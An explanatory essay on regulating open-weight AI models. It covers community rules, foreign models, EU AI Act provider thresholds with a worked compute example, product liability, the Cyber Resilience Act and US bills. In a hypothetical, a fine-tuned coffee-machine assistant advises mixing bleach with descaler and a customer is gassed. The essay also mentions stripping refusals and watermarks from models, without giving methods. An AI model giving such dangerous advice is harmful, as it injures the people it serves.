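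Communities disagree about rules, and the people who exchange models with their safeguards removed are a community too. If each group can choose its own rules, someone who wants a harmful answer will go to the group with the weakest ones. Community rules therefore make most sense for harms that stay mostly within the group that chose them, like insults on a forum. They make much less sense for help with a pathogen, where the people at risk had no say. Community rules also need upkeep. Volunteers may write a good policy in a weekend, but keeping it current in 20 languages takes paid staff.

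### Rules that stop at the border

Even if American companies and their critics agreed on defaults, the developers of many leading open-weight models would not have to follow them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as capable Chinese models. A developer who dislikes an American model's safeguards can download one of these instead. Likewise, China's content rules don't bind American developers.

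Companies have no common standard for deciding which models are safe to release openly. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that one company can consider a model too dangerous to release openly while another publishes a similar one after minimal evaluation. Licences also do little to restrict use across borders. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

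A country still has some influence over foreign models, because people usually get them through model hubs and hosting services. The model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in was Nvidia's version of a Chinese one, so an American company had a chance to change it first. Baseten offers GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek through Microsoft's cloud, which lets administrators restrict particular models. These checks don't apply to someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately.

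Hedlin proposes making safer models more attractive. The US government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. This would directly help fund developers of open models, some of whom struggle to raise money when they give away the weights. He also suggests sharing new safety methods with China, as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

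Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes offering leading laboratories legal protection instead of money. The laboratories want permission to cooperate on security without breaking competition law. To get it, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule after independent risk evaluations. The institute admits that it may be hard to find models that are both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

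Both proposals could improve the defaults that most developers get, but people would still have the less carefully built models they have already downloaded. The proposals would therefore help far more with harms that add up than with weakest-link harms.

### When does changing a model make someone its provider?

The European Union's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Article 53 requires these providers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

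Providers of free and open-source models don't have to meet the first two requirements, as long as they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They still need the copyright policy and training summary. The second requirement exists to help downstream developers, so the exemption may leave someone building on an open model with less information about its limits than someone building on a closed one.

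The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The provider must then test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice helps providers meet these duties. Özcan and colleagues explain that the Code encourages makers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release and on telling downstream users about the risks, because makers can't easily monitor these models afterwards.

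Fine-tuning can make a developer the provider of a new model, but usually doesn't. European Commission guidelines published in July 2025 set an approximate threshold: someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The new provider's duties mostly cover the modification.

A worked example shows how far most developers are from this limit. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens, therefore took

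$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (5 \times 10^{12}) = 2.1 \times 10^{23}$$

calculations, and a third of that is $7 \times 10^{22}$. Suppose the coffee-machine firm fine-tunes it three times over on 3,000 conversations of 500 tokens each. That is 4.5 million tokens, or about $1.9 \times 10^{17}$ calculations, some 370,000 times too few to make the firm a provider.

The firm stays below the limit even if the training destroys the model's refusals. So does someone who removes the refusals on purpose, since the quickest methods involve hardly any training. Computation is easy to measure, and a limit based on it spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how much less safe a model has become. The Commission could add a test of behaviour, such as whether a modification removed safeguards that the original provider relied on to control a systemic risk. It would then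 have to find the people responsible, many of whom upload under pseudonyms.

The coffee-machine firm would still have duties as the provider of an AI system, which the Act treats separately from the model inside it. It would have to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. If the firm adapted the assistant to screen job applicants, the much stricter rules for high-risk systems would apply to the assistant once they take effect.

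### Who pays when someone gets hurt?

The revised Product Liability Directive may matter more to the firm than the AI Act. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. EU countries must apply the directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

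Suppose a customer asks a firm's assistant how to clean a coffee machine, and it recommends mixing bleach with a descaler. The mixture gives off chlorine gas and the customer ends up in hospital. The firm put the assistant into use under its own name, so it would probably count as the manufacturer. Showing that the original model would have warned against mixing them would only make the firm's position worse, because the defect came from the fine-tuning. A disclaimer on the website wouldn't protect the firm, since manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract.

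It is less certain that the maker of the original model would share the cost. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects, but the volunteer who wrote it is not. A business that releases free weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service may not qualify for the exclusion. It could still defend itself by showing that the defect probably wasn't there when it released the model.

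The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover insults, biased hiring or purely financial losses, such as those caused by an invented refund policy. Other laws may apply to those. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a bereavement discount.

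| What happens | Who probably answers |
|---|---|
| The firm's assistant gives advice that injures a customer | The firm, under product liability law |
| The assistant promises a refund that the firm doesn't offer | The firm, under contract or consumer law |
| A hobbyist publishes a stripped model for free, and a company sells a product built on it that injures someone | The company |
| A criminal uses the hobbyist's model at home to plan a fraud | The criminal, with no clear product liability claim against the hobbyist |

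Liability therefore gives the coffee-machine firm a good reason to test its model after fine-tuning, which raises $b$ in the cost model, but it gives the hobbyist almost no reason to stop.

### What free-software foundations have to do

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices, and most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027. It would apply to a flaw in PyTorch's safe mode, but probably not to a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests. Manufacturers who sell software have to fix security flaws throughout a support period and check the components they build in, including free ones. A company that sells a product containing LiteLLM will therefore have to check LiteLLM's security.

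The Act mostly excludes free software that nobody sells, but it has an intermediate category for "open-source software stewards". These are organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use but aren't its manufacturer. The PyTorch Foundation would probably qualify. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report flaws that attackers are exploiting in software they help to develop, but they can't be fined for failing to do so.

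That is a sensible compromise, because a foundation facing large fines might stop supporting a free project that thousands of companies need. But the Act doesn't fund the duties it gives stewards. The companies that have to check their components might find it cheaper to pay a foundation to do it once for all of them, although the Act doesn't require them to. Hubs have even lighter responsibilities. According to the Act's introduction, merely hosting software on an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market.

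### Proposals in the United States

The FRONTIER Act, the main 2026 proposal in Congress to deal with risks from advanced models, is aimed at large developers. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July. According to a first reading by the blogger thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, it would require public safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, and would permanently override state laws on the subject. Its full licensing scheme would apply only above very high levels of revenue and AI spending, so it would not cover someone who removes a model's safeguards on a laptop.

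Defenders of open models objected that a regulator could later lower those thresholds. thezvi replied that no law can both let anyone upload any model, regardless of its capabilities, and prevent the catastrophes such a model might cause. This is true of weakest-link harms, but a law could still reduce many smaller harms without restricting uploads.

California has taken a narrower approach to hubs. AB 853, signed in October 2025, bars sites that offer generative models for download from knowingly providing ones that don't put the required hidden marks in the images, video or audio they make. The rule was due to start in January 2027. It makes hubs partly responsible for one safeguard, which their staff can check for far more easily than they can judge whether a model is dangerous. But anyone who downloads a model can still remove the marking code.
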